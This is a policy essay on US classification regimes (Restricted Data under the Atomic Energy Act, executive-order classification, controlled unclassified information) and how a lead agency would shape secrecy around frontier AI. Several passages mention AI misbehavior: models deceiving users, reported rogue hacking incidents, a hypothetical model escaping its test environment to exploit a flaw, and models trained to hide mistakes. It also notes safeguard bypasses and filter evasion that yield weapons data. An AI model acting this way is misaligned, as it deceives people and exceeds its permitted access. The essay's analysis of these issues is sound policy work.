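# Classification Regimes for Frontier AI and the Choice of Lead Agency

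## What is a secrecy regime, and why would the lead agency matter?

A secrecy regime is the set of laws, orders and practices a government uses to keep information from the public. It sets what counts as secret, who may see it, what those people must promise first, and how the information eventually becomes public. In the United States, Congress created one regime for nuclear weapons after the Second World War, and presidents maintain another, by executive order, for military, diplomatic and intelligence matters. A looser body of rules covers information that is sensitive but unclassified.

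Since 2024, some people have proposed that the US government run or supervise a national effort to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The federal body in charge, called the lead agency, would bring its existing legal powers, practices and secrecy rules to the effort.

### Where the idea of a national AI project comes from

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. One of them, *IV. The Project*, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalization possible but expected a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing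 or Lockheed Martin. The companies would more or less "voluntarily" join (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the inability of any private company to withstand the full force of Chinese espionage was nearly sufficient reason for such a project. His other reasons included the chain of command and the difficulty of controlling very capable systems.

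That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea some official standing. MeriTalk reported that the first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission said little about how to do this. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the mechanics to the executive branch.

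The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project persisted, and by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy misdirects policy. She cites other analysts' point that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful, generally usable model, a difference that bears directly on secrecy. AI companies routinely release such models because that is how they earn money.

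People still disagree about whether the government should take control of AI. In June 2026, Adam Thierer opposed it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that every major revolution in communications technology eventually prompts the same calls for central control. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it that October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

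### What there is to keep secret

Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of model weights and algorithmic breakthroughs. A national project would produce at least three more kinds of information that somebody might want to keep secret, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Guarding them is a bit like guarding an object, because they are stored in files on known machines and a thief has to get the files out. Keeping weights secret hinders outside science less than one might expect, since people can't learn anything just by reading the numbers. But it shuts out researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need the weights themselves.

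Training methods are harder to keep secret. They include the algorithms, the choice and preparation of data, and extensive know-how about what fails. Employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs, so keeping it secret means controlling people. Aschenbrenner predicted that this would involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

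A test of a dangerous ability consists of the questions, the threshold at which officials start to worry, and the score a particular model received. Publishing the questions can spoil the test, since developers could train on them. Publishing a score is a closer call, because it shows spies which model is most worth stealing but also tells banks and hospitals what to prepare for. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made classification the starting point for this kind of information. It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

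Models also find flaws in other people's systems. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that detects complicated software vulnerabilities and can work out how to exploit them. By early June, the company was crediting it with finding thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A list of unrepaired flaws is close to being a weapon, but it is much less dangerous once the flaws are repaired, so the need for secrecy has a natural end. Secrecy is also awkward because the engineers who maintain the software need the list most, and most of them have no security clearance. The same order set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to coordinate the finding and patching of such flaws with industry.

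The last of the five kinds is findings about a model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving its users or breaking into systems without authorization. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, mentions "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents." Secrecy looks most harmful here, because other laboratories may be using the same training methods and heading for the same trouble. There are still reasons to withhold some of these findings, since a precise account of what triggers the misbehavior would help people cause it deliberately.

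These kinds of information arrive together. Suppose a model under test scores above the threshold by leaving the test environment and exploiting an unknown flaw in a commercial product. The report would then contain a score, a live vulnerability and a safety finding. Government classifiers mark documents paragraph by paragraph, so in principle they could release the safety finding and withhold the rest. But somebody would have to put the safety finding in paragraphs that don't reveal the score or the vulnerability, and then spend time defending the release.

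### Clearance, need to know and compartments

Information that an official classifies under a presidential order becomes national security information at one of three levels. Confidential means that disclosure could damage national security, Secret that the damage could be serious, and Top Secret that it could be exceptionally grave. The president delegates the power to classify information in the first place, called original classification authority, only to named officials. Everyone else carries existing markings forward, so an analyst who copies a Secret paragraph into a new memo marks the new paragraph Secret too.

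A clearance is an agency's judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Normally only US citizens qualify, which matters because the AI field employs many foreign researchers. Even a reader with a Top Secret clearance must also have a need to know, which means that someone who holds the information has decided the reader requires it for a particular official task.

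For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which limit access even among people with a clearance. Compartments mainly protect intelligence sources and special access programs. People who enter one sign a further agreement and often read the material in a SCIF, a room built to prevent eavesdropping. In many cases they also accept prepublication review, which requires them to submit their writing to the government before publishing it.

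Placing a research group in this system restricts what its own members can see, as well as keeping out foreigners and journalists. Two cleared scientists in different compartments cannot check each other's results, or even learn that they are working on the same problem. A safety team with every clearance may still not see the training data if the person in charge of the data decides the team does not need it for its work.

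### Whose information is it?

Most frontier AI in the United States belongs to private companies. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building advanced models. These firms keep their unpublished information as trade secrets. They are free to publish a training method at any time, and sometimes they do.

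Classification by presidential order does not ordinarily cover privately funded research. It applies to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If a company discovers a better training method with its own money, it can sell the method, publish it or keep it secret. If the company discovers the same method under a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon may be able to classify it. Nuclear weapons information is the major exception, because the government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making it secret no matter who comes up with it.

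When a company joins the government's testing program, each comes to hold some of the other's secrets. Under the White House order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. The weights remain the company's property, while the benchmark and the resulting assessment belong to the government. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and adversarial testing, and that the sensitive information gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

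### Private laboratories under growing review

As of December 2026, no federal agency runs frontier model development. Supervision has grown over the year, and most of it is formally voluntary.

The June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported way to bypass their safeguards. The department ordered a halt only to foreign access, but the company had to take both models offline for all users for more than two weeks, according to the news report *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. The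 sequence of events is not in dispute, however, and a company that watched it would have good reason to treat a government request as closer to an order.

In August, the White House finalized the testing framework that came out of the order, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has a central part in the testing. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

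A second track began on September 29, when the president and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

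The more telling event for the choice of a lead agency came five days after the signing, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...*, 2026). The group coordinates policy and builds nothing, but it owes the president a report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). If a national project follows, an intelligence official will have led the group that defined the federal government's role in it.

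### The three regimes side by side

Such a project would have three bodies of secrecy law to draw on.

| | Restricted Data | National security information | Controls on unclassified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Many separate laws and rules, including those behind controlled unclassified information (CUI) and export controls |
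| Who decides | Congress, by definition in the Act; the Energy Department applies it | Officials with original classification authority | The agency responsible for the information, under the relevant rule |
| Does it cover private work? | Yes, on the government's reading | Only if the government owns or controls the information, or someone produces it for the government | CUI: only work for the government. Export controls: yes |
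| How secrecy ends | The Energy Department declassifies; no time limit | On a date or event the classifier sets, usually within 25 years | The agency lifts the control, or the rule stops applying |

Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment of creation without any official decision. National security information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect.

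### Why the agency settles so much

A researcher on a national project might notice that a new training method makes models hide their mistakes. If the Commerce Department is in charge, the finding probably starts out unclassified, and whether the researcher can publish it depends on the contract and on export rules. If the NSA is in charge, the work probably began inside a compartment, and the finding stays there until someone with authority releases it. If the Energy Department is in charge, the outcome depends partly on the subject. The department's special power covers only nuclear information, so a finding about dishonest models would fall under the president's classification order, like any other agency's secret, unless Congress widened the Atomic Energy Act. The researcher would still be working among people whose rules presume information is secret until someone releases it.

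The information in this example stays secret mainly because it started out secret, not because anyone decided that the public should not know. Releasing a secret takes effort and carries risk for the official who signs, so leaving it alone is easier and safer.

The past two years offer some evidence, though it is messier than the example. Before the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body within the Commerce Department. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as covered frontier models, and the benchmark is classified. Because the president moved the decision to an intelligence agency and classified the test in the same document, the secrecy cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of agency. The civilian arrangement was not especially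 open either. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

A president can overrule an agency's habits, and Congress can write a new statute. But someone has to ask them to do so early, because staff sign secrecy agreements and move into guarded buildings in the first months of a project. A later change of lead agency would not release staff from those agreements, and the duty to submit writing for review often lasts for life.

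## How does the "born secret" rule for nuclear data work, and does it already reach AI?

Two Princeton researchers think that the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, already covers what some AI models write, and perhaps some of the models themselves. Their argument depends on a short definition that Congress wrote with bombs and reactors in mind.

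### What counts as Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects, as quoted in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982).

The first clause covers the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons." Design and manufacture are what most people think of as nuclear secrets, while "utilization" adds military matters such as the weapons' location and power. The next clause, "the production of special nuclear material," covers plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel both bombs and reactors. A better way of enriching uranium therefore fits the definition even if its inventor only wants to supply power stations. The last clause, "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy," covers information about civilian nuclear power, most of which the government has since declassified.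 The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category under section 142 of the Act.

No clause in the definition depends on who produced the data or who paid for the work, and the government bases its claim over private work on the word "all." Steven Aftergood's *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001) gives the example of a private citizen who thinks up a bomb design and scribbles it on a napkin. On the government's theory, officials could lawfully take control of the napkin. "Born secret" is a nickname for this reading and does not appear in the Act.

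Regulations soften the rule considerably. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) tells officials to presume that new information fitting the definition is secret, but only until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination." The director may keep it secret only if there is reason to expect that its release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security." The director weighs, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a state or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or the economy. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while basic science, which here includes mathematics, physics and engineering, is presumed unclassified.

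### What Congress changed in 1954

The category dates from 1946, when Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, a near monopoly over nuclear materials and knowledge. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could commercialize nuclear technology under federal supervision (de La Bruyère, 2025). The new version also widened the definition by adding the word "design" (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

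Companies could not build reactors without seeing some of the secret data. So the 1954 Act contained new sections on releasing data, sharing it with the Pentagon and allies, and vetting contractors and licensees. One of the Act's stated purposes, in the U.S. Code, is to control and declassify Restricted Data "so as to encourage scientific and industrial progress." The born secret rule also became more important because private laboratories would now be producing nuclear information.

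### How data leaves the category

The Energy Department now holds the classification powers of the former Atomic Energy Commission. The U.S. Code requires the department to review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever can be published without undue risk. If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Pentagon must also agree to the release, and the president decides if the two departments can't agree.

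Restricted Data has no time limit, so a document from 1950 stays secret until an authorized official declassifies it. A leak doesn't end the secrecy either. If a nuclear secret appears in a newspaper, people with access to the real data may not confirm it, correct it or discuss whether it is classified.

Data can also leave the Restricted Data category and remain classified. Formerly Restricted Data, for example, is information, mainly about the military use of weapons, that the Energy and Defense departments jointly decide they can protect well enough as ordinary defense information. An Energy Department official said in 2010 that it included some highly sensitive design information, on subjects such as arming and fuzing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*. A second category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear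 Information, covers other countries' nuclear programs. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence jointly move this information out of Restricted Data so that intelligence agencies can work with it more easily.

Until 2013, data could move only from Restricted Data to the less strict category, Formerly Restricted Data. Congress then let the Energy Department move data back with the consent of the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* describes the two categories as "equally inaccessible to the public." When the rules proved too strict for military and intelligence staff, the government eased access for them but not for the public.

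### Who may see it, and the penalties for disclosure

Restricted Data has its own clearance process. Before contractors' or licensees' employees can see it, the U.S. Code requires an investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that their access will not endanger national security. The Energy Department's clearances, called Q and L, result from this process, and a Top Secret clearance from another agency does not substitute for them. The Pentagon may give its own staff and contractors access, but only to data they need for their duties, and only if the Secretary of Defense finds that its vetting reasonably matches the Energy Department's. A national AI project with staff from several agencies would face these requirements as soon as any of its work involved nuclear weapons.

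The main criminal provision in the U.S. Code applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully," and discloses it to another person. The maximum penalty is life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years if the person only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

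A separate offense covers insiders and would be easier to prove because it does not require intent to harm the country. It applies to current and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, and to contractors' employees. They commit a crime if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. The offense covers contractors of any federal agency, not just the Energy Department, so on its face it already applies to an AI company that sells its services to the Pentagon.

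The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against a person who is "about to" violate the Act, so the government need not wait for a disclosure. That power, more than the threat of prison, could stop the release of an AI model.

### Why a president cannot simply abolish it

A president could replace Executive Order 13526, the basis for ordinary classification, but only Congress can repeal the statute that created Restricted Data. Section 142 of that statute also gives the Energy Department the power to release data, in some cases jointly with the Pentagon, and involves the president only when the two disagree.

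Presidents still have a good deal of influence, since they appoint the Energy Secretary and can press for the release of particular facts. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could release a nuclear secret on constitutional authority alone. Congress seems to have thought not, because in 1992 it gave the president express power to publish data about the American stockpile if Russia and other former Soviet states agreed to do the same. There would have been little point in granting that power if the president already had it. Congress took it away in 1994.

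The regulations are easier to remove than the Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, would have made the nuclear classification rules lapse after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew the measure on July 9 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

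That proposal could increase nuclear secrecy. If the rules lapsed, the Act's definition would still apply to everyone, but without the presumption that mathematics is unclassified, the instruction to resolve significant doubt in favor of openness, or the safeguards for private inventors.

### A student's bomb and a private enrichment process

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government then classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

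That last detail is less certain than the rest. When the Federation of American Scientists corrected its own account of privately generated nuclear secrets, it relied on Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Energy Department's classification office, and Bryan Siebert, who had run it before him. They recalled cases involving laser enrichment and laser fusion, and the correction does not mention Phillips. Both were speaking from memory, so the omission proves little. Under the government's theory, if the design was workable, the paper was Restricted Data when Phillips wrote it, with or without a classification order.

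The SILEX case is better documented. SILEX is a process for enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. On June 26, 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data, but did not identify them. The owners did not contest the decision, which an official described to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial."

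SILEX shows that the government will use the power against private work, but it is little evidence of whether a court would uphold it, since nobody went to court. In an earlier case, Siebert recalled, officials considered some of the fusion technology of a private company, KMS Fusion, to be classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report to it once a process had been shown to work, so that the Commission could advise on classification.

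SILEX also shows that "born secret" does not quite describe how the system works. Work on the process began nine years before the announcement, which followed a decision by a cabinet secretary. Since the late 1990s, the department's regulations have allowed only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify privately generated information, in writing and with a public notice. Yet officials must also presume that new information within the definition is secret from the start. A private inventor could therefore hold something presumptively secret that no one has yet classified. In the meantime, anyone who produces material that might contain Restricted Data must have the department review it before publishing. That duty applies to "any person," which includes corporations, so it would apply to an AI company.

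### The argument that the Act covers AI

Zhang and Henderson conclude that an AI model that gives someone instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if everything in its training text was public. They reason that the Act applies regardless of who worked out the information, so using a computer should make no difference. The Act can also apply to a new combination of public facts. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without classified documents.

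Their claim about weights is more tentative. If the public can retrieve nuclear information embedded in a model's weights, then the model, or perhaps only the weights responsible, might be secret from the moment training put the information there. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs are secret. They also think that either the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

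In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those involving nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Because the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law, Zhang and Henderson suspect that it may already displace the nuclear part of any similar bill.

All of this describes what the government could do. How convincing it is depends heavily on the kind of AI system involved.

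### A closed model with filters

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the public never receives the weights, so on Zhang and Henderson's account only the outputs matter. If the developer's filters block dangerous answers, no user learns a secret and there is nothing to prosecute. But if a user gets around the filters and obtains a real design, the developer has arguably disclosed Restricted Data. The developer would reply that it neither knew nor had reason to believe that this user would harm the United States.

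A blocked answer may also cause legal problems. The regulations apply to anyone who "generates" information that might be Restricted Data, and a filter normally acts on text that the model has already written. If that text is logged, the company may be storing a nuclear secret on an unapproved machine, and an employee without a clearance may open the log to see why the filter was triggered. The rules were not designed for this situation. A sensible official would probably only ask the company to delete the file, but the company would be relying on that official's discretion.

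Testing is a harder problem. A responsible developer wants to know whether its model can reveal weapons secrets, but its staff cannot judge the model's answers because the correct ones are classified. Officials who know the correct answers are not allowed to tell uncleared people which of the model's answers are right. The developer therefore needs the government's help, which is one reason Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, to test its models.

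### An open-weight model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the outputs, because users can undo the model's refusal training and the developer cannot recall the copies. Zhang and Henderson consider the release of weights the most urgent case for clear government guidance. It is also where the Act would do the most damage to ordinary AI practice.

It is unclear whether weights "contain" data at all. The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the medium that holds it. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights is certainly matter in this sense, and because the definition includes "reveals," the government would not need to find a blueprint inside the file. The criminal provision is also broad, covering objects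 "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Its list of objects includes a "model," though Congress meant a physical model.

Whether a model's weights count as Restricted Data might depend on whether they store the data or only let the model work it out. If a leaked weapons report was in the training text and the model recites its measurements whenever someone asks, the weights hold the report roughly as a compressed file would, and calling them Restricted Data seems fair. A model that has learned only textbook physics and is good at engineering might also help a skilled user produce a weapon design after weeks of prompting. But so might a physicist with a good library, and nobody thinks the physicist's brain is classified. The Act covers data, and an ability to work something out is not data until somebody uses it.

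Real models will mostly fall somewhere between these two, and it may not be possible to tell which one a given model resembles. Because a developer cannot look for a bomb design in the weights themselves, it can only question the model, and if no secret comes out, the developer may have asked the wrong questions. If weights were treated as secret from the moment of training, every engineer with access to the file and every cloud company storing it might hold Restricted Data with no clearance and no way to find out. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret would narrow the problem in theory, but a developer would have a hard time proving that it had removed the right ones.

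The other major objection concerns intent. A company that releases a general-purpose model to millions of people usually has no reason to believe that they will use nuclear data against the United States. Zhang and Henderson answer that the judge in the 1979 case all but assumed this element once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They add that developers have supplied evidence against themselves, citing Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

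The answer is only partly persuasive. The ruling does not bind other courts, and unlike the magazine's editors, who knew what was in their article, a developer may not know what is in its weights. A general warning about future models is also weak evidence about a particular one. If courts accepted such warnings as proof, a company would be legally safer testing less and publishing nothing about the risks, which is the opposite of what a government should want.

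The government could avoid most of the problem by having the Energy Department write to a company that a specific model reveals weapons data. The company could then hardly claim it didn't know if it released the model anyway, and the Attorney General could ask for an injunction. In practice the Act is more useful for stopping an announced release than for punishing one that has already happened.

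### An agent working from public sources

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, searching for documents, writing code and running calculations. Suppose an agent starts from a vague request, collects hundreds of public papers, resolves the contradictions between them, runs simulations and writes up a workable weapon design. Of the three cases, this one fits the Act best, because the agent has done roughly what Phillips did in 1976.

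The agent's report could be classified on two grounds, even though each document the agent read was unclassified. Under the Energy Department's regulations, combining two unclassified facts in a particular way can produce a classified statement, which is called classification by association. A large collection of unclassified items can also become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness, which is called classification by compilation.

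The objection is that compilation has no clear stopping point. The agent's notes become secret somewhere between a harmless reading list and a finished design. Under the regulations, a trained classifier may decide whether the notes are secret if a classification guide covers the topic. Otherwise the decision goes to the director of the Office of Classification. Guides on such subjects are often classified themselves, so the user, the developer and the agent don't have the document that shows where the line is.

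It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. Software is not a "person" under the Act. A user who runs an agent on a private computer and tells no one has created Restricted Data but has not disclosed it, so the offense of communicating it would not apply. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company has arguably delivered the design to the user, though it would say that it had rented out a tool. Either description would be defensible, and no court has had to choose between them.

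Agents also weaken the case for secrecy. One test for classifying new information is whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish. If cheap agents could regularly rebuild a design from the public record, the government would find it harder to justify classifying that design under this test. Zhang and Henderson end by wondering whether policy should put less effort into restricting information and more into the later steps toward a weapon. Phillips had wanted much the same thing, because a design is useless without the plutonium.

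### What the Act leaves out

Most of what a national AI project would want to protect has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Foreign governments would badly want the method, and releasing it might do more harm than releasing many old weapons documents. But it isn't data about atomic weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy, so it is not Restricted Data, and the department presumes that mathematics and engineering are unclassified.

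Only a nuclear connection could change this. If a weapons laboratory trained a model on secret bomb simulations, the weights could well reveal Restricted Data. A general description of the training method would still fall outside the category if it revealed nothing about the simulations. This would be true even if weapons designers found the method useful. They have relied on advances in computing since the 1940s, and the government has not treated computer science as a nuclear secret.

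## What can a president classify by executive order?

A president's classification order might cover a method for training a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power, depending mostly on who paid for the method and who holds it. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover such a method because it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

Congress never passed a law creating this second system. Presidents built it on their constitutional authority over defense and foreign affairs, and Congress has accepted it indirectly, for instance by exempting properly classified documents from the Freedom of Information Act. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government. Its August 2026 publication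 *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* identifies the order as the source of the rules. The White House set out in June 2022 to overhaul the system, but the effort had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

### The four conditions

The order allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold together.

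Only an official with original classification authority can decide to classify information in the first place. The president and vice president have this authority, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. Some of them can delegate it in writing to a named person or position. Only government officials can receive it, so an engineer at an AI company can never make an original classification decision, even on a Top Secret project.

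The government can classify information only if it owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or has it under its control. Most of what a private laboratory knows does not meet this test. The order does not define "control," so whether the term covers material that a company has lent to an agency is unclear.

The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects. Several could fit AI work, including cryptology and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security. The broadest is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security," which an official could probably apply to almost any frontier training method.

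Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national defense or foreign relations, and must be able to "identify or describe" the damage. The marking on the document need only cite the subject category. The damage is easy to describe for a cheap training method, which would help a rival military catch up. It is harder to describe for a finding that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their users, but an official could still argue that the finding would teach an adversary how to sabotage an American system.

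Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They may not classify anything to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials who knowingly break these rules can lose their jobs. But the order creates no rights that an outsider can enforce in court, and a bad motive is difficult to prove when a document also contains information whose release could plausibly do harm.

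Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security," but this rule protects AI researchers less than it seems to. The order does not define "basic" or "clearly related," and most work on training frontier models is arguably applied. A study of how neural networks represent concepts might qualify as basic, but an official could still argue that it is clearly related to national security by citing the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum whose opening sentence ranks AI among the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security. The rule therefore gives the most protection to research in fields the government does not regard as strategic.

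Model weights raise fewer legal questions under the executive order than under the Atomic Energy Act. The order defines information as communicable knowledge or "documentary material, regardless of its physical form," so a government-owned file of weights meets the definition whatever it contains. A training dataset could also be classified, even if every item in it is public, because the order allows a compilation to be classified when it reveals something sensitive that the separate items do not.

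### Levels, compartments and time limits

An official who is unsure which of the three levels to use must choose the lower one. The lowest level, Confidential, is falling out of use. Of the 1,661 officials with delegated classification authority in fiscal 2024, ISOO counted only four who could classify no higher than Confidential.

Two kinds of restriction can be added to the classification levels. Sensitive compartmented information, usually called a compartment, protects intelligence sources, methods and analysis, under rules set by the Director of National Intelligence. A special access program similarly protects other secrets, such as a new aircraft or weapon. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the principal deputies of these six officials may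 create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it.

Under the order, the number of people inside a special access program should also be "reasonably small." That would suit a team guarding one set of weights but is a poor fit for a laboratory of several thousand people. A lead agency would probably have to split the laboratory into many programs, which would make it harder for scientists to check each other's work. Outside supervision is also weaker, because an agency head can limit ISOO's access to an especially sensitive program to ISOO's director alone.

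Every original classification decision must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. The exceptions are information that would reveal a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. After 25 years, records of permanent historical value become public automatically, even if no one has reviewed them, unless the agency has an approved exemption. Exempt records face further deadlines at 50 and 75 years.

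Ten years is a very long time in AI, and the training methods of 2016 are mostly of historical interest now. Naming an event that ends the classification is much more useful. An official could classify a software flaw until its maker has repaired it, or a test score until the developer releases the model, and the secrecy would then end automatically. But a new document based on several classified sources must carry the longest time limit among them, so a safety report that cites one source with a 25-year limit will usually get a 25-year limit too.

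An agency can disclose classified information before the deadline in two cases. It can release information that still qualifies as secret if the public interest in it outweighs the damage, though the order describes such cases as exceptional. In an emergency, with an imminent threat to life or to the defense of the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances. An agency could use this emergency power to warn another laboratory that a model was about to do something dangerous. The information would stay classified, so the laboratory could act on the warning but not publish it.

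### One training method in four situations

If a company invents the cheap training method with its own money and without using classified information, no official can classify it, because the government neither owns nor controls it and did not commission it. This is true even if a foreign military would want the method. The company decides whether to publish, subject to other laws such as export controls. Under the Pentagon's 2006 manual for contractors, work done outside a classified contract could be classified only if it incorporated classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

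The first of those exceptions can affect privately funded work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractor staff who restate classified information "in new form" must give the new material the same classification, without a new decision by any official. An engineer might learn on a secret project that a certain approach to training fails, then return to the company's commercial team. If her next design depends on that knowledge, part of a privately funded method may already be classified, and she has to notice this herself. A company that wants to avoid this problem in its commercial work has to keep the two groups of engineers apart.

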